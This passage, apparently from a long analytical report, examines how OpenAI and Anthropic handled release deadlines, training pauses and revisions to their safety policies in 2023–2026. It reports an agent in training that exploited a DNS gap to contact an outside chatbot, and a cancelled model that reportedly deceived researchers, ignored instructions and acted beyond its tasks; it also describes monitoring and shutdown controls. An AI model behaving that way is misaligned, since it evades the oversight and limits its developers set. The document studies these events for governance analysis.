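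Employees who raise warnings also have to consider what may happen to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

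OpenAI denied this. It said all three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and a research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Korbak said managers had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details in writing. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

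The January policy offers limited protection in such a dispute. OpenAI protects good-faith reports to public authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit, and the company lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who works with outside evaluators therefore depends on OpenAI's view of what they may share. The fairest test of the company's explanation would be how it treated other employees who mishandled similar information but had not criticized its approach to safety.

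## Release decisions under deadline pressure

When testing leaves it unclear whether a warning sign points to a real danger, the people deciding on the release have to make that judgment. By then the company may have given customers a date, and a rival may be about to launch a better model. The decision-makers can see what they would lose by testing for another week, but they don't know whether the extra testing would uncover a danger.

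### Who can hold up a launch

OpenAI's published documents describe most of the steps between a finished model and its system card. The last column of the table lists the costs a company in its position would normally face.

| Step | Who can delay it | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Final version of the model | Research leaders, who decide when to stop training | Computing time, and a later start for the tests |
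| Tests | Safety staff and outside testers, by reporting a problem or asking for more time | Days taken from an announced schedule |
| Advisory review | The Safety Advisory Group, by recommending more safeguards | Engineering work, and a dispute with the product team |
| Executive decision | Company leaders | Revenue, and perhaps a lead over a rival |
| Board oversight | The Safety and Security Committee | The same, plus an open disagreement between directors and executives |
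| Launch | Executives, or a government that raises concerns | The same, plus broken promises to customers |
| System card | The staff who write and approve it | Almost no revenue, if the model is already on sale |

The people closest to the evidence can ask for a delay but usually cannot impose one. Testers report what they find, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation. The board's committee, however, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Under the changes announced in that update, the committee became independent, with Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as its chair, and Altman left it.

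Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough to use this power. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from autumn 2026, reports that nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the company's board. Kolter is one of the two exceptions. The page also cites doubts about how much a few part-time directors can do.

Delays in training can shorten testing without anyone deciding that the model needs less of it. Suppose a company plans to finish training a model on 1 May and launch it on 21 May, which leaves 20 days for tests. If training overruns by 12 days and the launch date stays fixed, the testers have 8 days. The system card, by contrast, is easy to put off until after the launch, because finishing it a week late hardly hurts the company. SB 53 has made this less tempting for large developers, because their risk summary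 is now due by the launch.

### Four measures of a launch

With the right dates, an outsider can measure how much room a schedule left for safety work:

- **Testing window:** the days between the final version of the model and its launch.
- **Outside access:** the days before launch during which testers from outside the company could use the model.
- **Card delay:** the days between the launch and the system card.
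- **Version match:** whether the company shipped the same model that it tested.

The card delay is the easiest to calculate because both dates are normally public. The testing window is much harder to calculate because companies rarely announce the day they stopped changing a model.

A short testing window may be enough if the tests are automated and staff have already examined nearly identical versions, but even a long window may be worth little if the tested version differs from the released one. Suppose testers spend 60 days on a model, then the company trains it further and launches the new version 5 days later. The company can truthfully advertise two months of testing, but the released version was available to test for only 5 days, and the last round of training may have weakened a safeguard or added an ability. The EU's Code of Practice does provide a benchmark for outside access,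 recommending twenty business days.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to launch

OpenAI published enough dates about Astra to try all four measures. On Friday 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations, the company said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) linked to the system card the same day.

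OpenAI published the card on launch day and later revised it several times, so a reader in October had more information than a customer at launch.

It is unclear how long OpenAI had to test Astra before launch. The launch came 27 days after the first public warning, but the testing window was 27 days only if OpenAI finished the model on 7 August. If it finished in July, the window was longer. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If Astra was one of them, it was still in training in early August, and the final version had fewer than 27 days of testing.

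The overview also does not state how many days outside testers had. If they received Astra on 7 August, they had 19 weekdays before the launch, one fewer than the Code recommends, but they may have received it earlier.

OpenAI writes that it checked Astra against jailbreaks found in previous rounds of testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Companies should repeat old tests when a model changes between rounds, so this counts in OpenAI's favour, but it does not establish that the last round tested the version customers received.

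The Critical designation and the launch were only two days apart, but OpenAI had been preparing since at least 7 August. Before the release, it encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the model more strictly and added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. Limiting features in this way lets a company keep its launch date while delaying the riskiest part of the product.

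Fewer dates are available for other 2026 launches. The hours that government testers spent on GPT-5.3-Codex don't show how long they had the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model card came seven days after the updated Deep Think, but that counts as a delay in publishing the card only if both products ran on the same model. OpenAI's launch schedule gives a rough idea of the pressure. The company released Astra on 3 September and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned another flagship for October. If the same safety staff reviewed all of them, they had to prepare more than one release decision at a time.

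### Launches with little testing or no card

Complaints about hurried releases predate the current models. According to The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she later voted to fire Altman, but the documents would show whether she is right. A board can use its power to delay a launch only if it knows what the reviewers decided, and in this account the directors would have relied on Altman's word if Toner had not checked.

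OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows why the measures need to stay separate. In July, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes much longer preparation, in which more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who between them spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model for several months.

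Both accounts can be true. The outside testers worked on snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training, possibly for months, while staff rushed the tests for catastrophic risk in about a week shortly before launch. The early work would have exposed general weaknesses in time to fix them, but it could not show whether the final model had crossed a threshold.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The company attributed the change to greater efficiency, including automated tests, and a spokesperson called its practices rigorous. Automation plausibly explains faster repetitive tests, such as sending a model ten thousand harmful requests. It is a less convincing explanation when experts have to discover what a model can do, because they cannot automate a test for a danger nobody has thought of yet.

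The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. On OpenAI's reading, no commitment applied. That reading is harder to accept because the company had not reliably published cards on time for the models it did consider frontier. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launch, and the card described the product as a frontier model.

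Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Before the card appeared, Fortune reported that Google had violated promises it made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. In August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and it had labelled the first release experimental. Its position is disputed because people outside the company could use the model regardless of the label. The delay itself is undisputed, and a similar one could now be unlawful under SB 53.

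The evidence is stronger for missing cards, which anyone could see, than for compressed testing, where the accounts depend largely on unnamed staff and testers. None of these cases shows that a longer test would have found a danger that the company missed. They support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI and Google have treated the launch date as more fixed than the safety work around it.

### A judgment and a government request

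Companies have also delayed releases for safety, and the cause of a delay affects what we can infer about the rules they follow in practice. If a company accepts a delay because its policy requires one, the policy has some force. A delay after an accident shows only that the company reacts to accidents, and a delay that a government demands is weak evidence of what the company would have done on its own.

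In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed the public release of a model's weights. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), Altman's reason was that the company could not take the weights back after releasing them. He cited no threshold, accident or official request. The decision looks like ordinary judgment about an irreversible step, and OpenAI released the model the next month.

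OpenAI postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity, then scheduled it for 9 July, weeks later (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The postponement is good evidence that officials can delay a launch, but no evidence that OpenAI's own policy would have delayed this one.

### OpenAI's pause in August

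On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that the Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. The framework's wording is a little looser and requires a pause only if the safeguards for a Critical model are not ready.

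OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had shown how urgent they were. The dates give this some support. The company began restricting work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, 25 days before concluding that it had. This was more cautious than a strict reading of the rule requires.

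But the rule only partly explains what OpenAI did. The pause affected more than Astra, and the company also tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of its test environments, the controls that had failed in July. The framework's text had not changed since April 2025, yet in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought the text required. Astra's higher rating may explain the stricter response, since the duties at Critical are clearer. The July incident is at least as likely an explanation. The best reading is that the rule gave OpenAI a reason to stop, which it took seriously because of the incident.

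Concern about staff departures may also have influenced the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. The company's heads of ethics and of safety systems had both recently left. Toner saw the pause as a good sign and wrote that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard instead of fixing a delay in advance. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking alignment inside a company to influence how long such efforts last.

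A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had taken the opposite position, saying that its most capable models did not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had a reason to present its choice as the responsible one.

Astra reached customers 16 days after OpenAI announced the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had not said when the largest training run would resume.

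### Eleven days in September

An incident plainly caused the next pause. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents, OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to examine it three minutes later, and staff stopped the task after two and a half hours.

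The task ran about two hours past OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. The company may have put this alert in a lower class, which would mean that two months after the Hugging Face break-in, it did not count an agent in training that had reached the internet as a most severe case. Otherwise, staff missed the new deadline the first time it is publicly known to have mattered.

The company then took the much more drastic step of stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It found the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. Eleven days is a serious interruption for a leak that gave the agent only limited access. OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop, a system called Control Room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

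The pause did not stop product launches. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, dates the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the week after 20 September, while training of the strongest models was paused. This may be fine, since the company had presumably finished testing these smaller models. But a pause in research can leave the release schedule unchanged, so the length of a pause is a poor measure of what the company gave up commercially.

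### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet its safety standards.

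Test results stopped the release, as a safety policy is supposed to ensure. No government involvement or accident outside the company appears in these accounts. The case is the best evidence that OpenAI does not always put its launch date first, and a prediction that the company would interpret its rules to allow the release would have been wrong.

Two things weaken this example. Deceiving researchers is not one of the dangers for which the Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds, so the model probably failed a different standard, perhaps the alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced with Astra. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release the model. Few customers would pay for an agent that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission, and a company can recover much of the lost revenue if it soon ships a repaired version. A harder test would be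 a model that customers love and that fails only an evaluation of whether it helps people make weapons.

### Reviews before the launch date

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which it tried to move release decisions earlier. According to 日本時事新聞, a model passes through three stages under the new process: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and public release. Both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

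The review before employees use a model could matter most. Once employees start using it, the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. Delay is also easier at this point than before a public launch, because no customer is waiting. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests by outside organizations before release and reviews the alerts from employee use.

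The Hugging Face incident led to these reviews, but they are now a standing rule, so any delay they cause will be easier to attribute to policy. The Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision at each stage, and the board's committee oversees the process, so the outcome of a review that executives dislike would still depend on the same people and powers as before. OpenAI also hopes to base decisions about continuing a training run on safety arguments like those used in aviation, but calls that standard an aspiration.

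### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model at an even earlier stage. It had moved the start of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the laws he wants. In the passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he denies that any incident or suspected incident caused it. He writes that Anthropic had decided to require a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

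By this account, neither an incident nor a government caused the delay, and Anthropic had only just adopted the rule. The delay is therefore a weak test of whether the company obeys rules that have become inconvenient, but good evidence that it will sometimes tighten a rule to its own disadvantage. In August, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause. Holding a more powerful generation of models to a higher standard is consistent with that position, though the change also came after OpenAI had twice stopped work.

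Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. Those staffing changes are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

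Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Anthropic's six-week delay may gain the world much less than six weeks, because its rivals can keep training. The value of the delay therefore depends largely on what Anthropic does with the time. If it makes its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

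## Missed deadlines and rewritten commitments

Companies have missed some of their deadlines for safety work. When a company falls behind on a commitment, it can admit the failure and leave the wording unchanged, or it can rewrite the commitment.

### Promises made to governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders search their models for flaws, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

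Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording, and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. A company earned a point when its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

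The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment, and the other five averaged only a little over half. Its three indicators were security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

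A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero on securing its model weights may still have protected them. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Relying on company documents can also make scores too high. For example, OpenAI could earn a point for advancing safety research by publishing some, regardless of whether it granted the Superalignment team's requests for compute. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders could verify than of how often companies broke their commitments.

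The White House also broadened the commitments between the first two rounds of signing. The July text covered models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released several models without triggering it. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Signatories to the 2024 Seoul commitments were to publish their safety policies by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and adopted its policy in August, six months late. A draft does not commit a company to anything, though xAI could argue that its draft met the requirement.

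### Shortfalls that Anthropic reported itself

Outsiders can see whether a company has a policy by a certain date, but usually not whether the company follows it internally. In October 2024, after a year under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. The list is still in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

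| What the first policy called for | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Replaced the tasks without amending the policy, which was ambiguous on this point | Removed the ambiguity |
| Tests that bring out what a model can do | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps |
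| A safety margin for models scaled up sixfold | Did not design the tests in one area to establish the margin | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict this confidently |

Of the four shortfalls, the missing testing techniques bore most directly on safety, because a test without them can make a dangerous model look harmless. They include letting a model attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer, and having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it judged that all four posed minimal risk.

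Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests by three months, which both corrected a problem and lowered the standard. It wrote that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. But the delay was only three days, which does not explain an extension that long. A rule allowing a two-week extension, with a published reason, would have solved the same problem and kept the tests frequent.

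The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, since nobody outside the company could have known which techniques its testers had left out. It is also limited, because the company reviewed itself and decided what to report.

### Two changes in the spring of 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, regardless of what competitors did. The version of 15 April 2025 added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

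Suppose OpenAI requires a filter that stops 95 of 100 attack requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 60. Under a clause still in force, OpenAI could then accept a filter that stops 80, if it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. The case for the clause is that a stricter filter protects few people when an attacker can use the other model. The drawback is that the least careful company with an equally capable model determines how far everyone else may lower their safeguards.

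Anthropic made a less conspicuous change a month later. The third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, set safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. The ASL-3 security standard originally required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled employee stealing a model for money. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

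Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it was easy to miss because it was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarize the security standard in the same words, as high protection against "non-state attackers". Both versions also refer to the White House commitments, which included safeguards against insider threats.

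Holden Karnofsky, who was then advising on the policy at Anthropic, later acknowledged that people had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protecting the weights from technical staff with authorized access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. His account supports Anthropic's view that the amendment cleared up confusion, but it also suggests that the company would have had trouble launching on time under the stricter reading. The amendment clearly rewrote the commitment, although nobody outside the company can say whether its security would have fallen short of the original requirement.

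### Anthropic drops the pause

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed a central commitment. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research centre GovAI, though the views are their own.

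| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic pauses training and release | No commitment to pause |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Requires ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has made the risks of misaligned goals acceptable | No separate threshold |
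| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by an AI system | No category of its own | New category |
| ASL-3 protections already in use | Required | Still required |

The old pause was always conditional. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that the new policy mainly reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

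Anthropic has revised the policy four more times without restoring the commitment to pause. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing Anthropic, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as the newest (Anthropic, 2026).

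The weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether new wording is stricter. Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals describes a model that significantly helps an expert-backed team cause damage "far beyond" COVID-19. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, so more weapons qualify. But the model must also be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is a higher bar than significant help.

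### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had been pushing for the change for about a year. He argues that the original policy was meant mainly to make the company build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to spread agreement about the dangers, rather than to make one company stop. By that measure it partly worked. He believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with biological weapons. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause.

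He then argues that tests rarely show when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) gives biology as the example in its announcement of version 3.0. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company cannot make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

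Another premise is that Anthropic could not meet the next level of safeguards by itself. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause that might last for years. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". This is weaker support than it seems, because version 2.2 set the ASL-4 security standard as its minimum for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, and Williams and Freund equate that with RAND's SL4, one level lower. Version 2.2 did add that a higher standard might prove necessary.

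Together, the unclear tests and the unreachable safeguards put staff under pressure to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because declaring that it had would force the company to stop. Karnofsky's account of this bias is credible because he is describing his own company. Anthropic's record from two weeks before the change supports his account. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that such findings were becoming "more subjective than we would like". Keeping the rule and giving the decision to someone outside the company could also relieve this pressure.

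Finally, Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic stopped while the danger was still ambiguous, rivals would take the lead and the public would dismiss the pause as a false alarm. In its policy, Anthropic adds that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. OpenAI remained among the leading developers after its two pauses in 2026, but they lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a halt of several years.

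Karnofsky concludes that a company should separate what would make AI safe worldwide from what it can do alone, and set itself demanding but achievable goals. He wanted to make the change early because dropping the rule when it applied would have taught other companies that such rules can be discarded. He is claiming what Argyris and Schön call double-loop learning, since Anthropic questioned the rule's aim as well as its details.

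The argument is strongest against an automatic halt of unlimited length, and much weaker as a justification for having no required halt at all. Anthropic could have promised to halt for 30 days at a threshold, publish its evidence and have its board decide whether to continue. A 30-day halt would probably not hand the industry to a less careful rival.

### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but also decides what counts as a good argument. He accepts that a company cannot know all its red lines in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if the company cannot name any.

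Williams and Freund began with a similar reaction and became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits high risk will not draw the same public scrutiny as breaking a promise to pause. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They think it would have been worse for Anthropic to keep the rule and then use the exception for reckless rivals, because the company would have had a reason to understate the risk it was adding.

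They also argue that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind all of them. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with outside audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to slow development at the frontier. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

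On 18 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, notes that the criticism came as Anthropic prepared to go public.

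The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, so the statement is better evidence of lost trust than of agreement on an alternative. The charge of racing also applies to Anthropic's competitors, but the charge about the pause is more specific to Anthropic, which had made the promise and won credit for it.

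### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 introduced two public documents. The first is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company went ahead with them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports its case on sabotage with eight separate claims. The weaknesses it lists include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment.

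An outside review is required only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the public report. Anthropic has begun such reviews before they were required, and METR reviewed the August section on automated research.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals with target dates. The goals are nonbinding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had finished or closed several by 19 October 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the goals' original wording and target dates.

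| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no new goal afterwards |
| Begin ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Under way by 2 April |
| Study a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
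| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak result is the most convincing. Anthropic compared its automated attacker with outsiders who had earned rewards for defeating its biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself but has promised to publish more detail.

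The constitution goal went less well. Anthropic had planned to test its safety arguments thoroughly with deliberately misaligned models, but admits it did less of this than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because those checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop an expensive check, although a safeguard against rare failures will often find nothing. In July, Anthropic had also changed its 90-day deadline for publishing a new constitution. The 90 days now start when the company deploys a model trained on the new text, rather than when it updates the text internally. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but the change can delay publication by months.

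The roadmap has made such changes visible. When Anthropic postponed the security study, it wrote that it had moved the resources to more general security work, and readers can check whether that work meets its July 2027 deadline. The old policy left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, so outsiders could not have tracked progress towards them in the same way.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

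The situation the new policy was written for soon arose. The policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In Version 3.4's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company also meets the threshold if it expects that pace, provided automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to continue.

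On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. METR had calculated from the figures in the private August report that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97, which in the policy's example would be a gain of about 76 times a year. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not met the threshold by July.

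Under version 2.2, a finding like this would have led to a very demanding security requirement. Williams and Freund note that the new threshold uses Anthropic's earlier working definition of its highest AI research threshold. Before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold, Anthropic would have needed to protect the model's weights against state attackers. Anthropic's finding concerned future models, so the requirement might not have applied yet, but it would have applied to those models when they arrived.

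The announcement supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid about its models when a finding does not force it to stop. The support is limited because Anthropic made the announcement in a prospectus, where hiding a major risk from investors can be illegal. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Version 3.4 requires some action at this threshold. For example, Anthropic must keep complete records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for sabotage and security threats. The roadmap's target date for that system is 1 January 2027, more than seven weeks after the company declared the threshold met. Three weeks before the declaration, Anthropic had retired the constitution goal, which overlaps with the alignment assessments that the policy requires at the same threshold. The company says those assessments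 continue.

### Whether the law makes written promises thinner

One criticism of laws such as SB 53 is that they discourage ambitious promises. A company that can be fined for violating its framework has a reason to write a cautious legal document and put its bolder commitments elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures, by contrast, let companies pursue aims besides reducing their legal risk.

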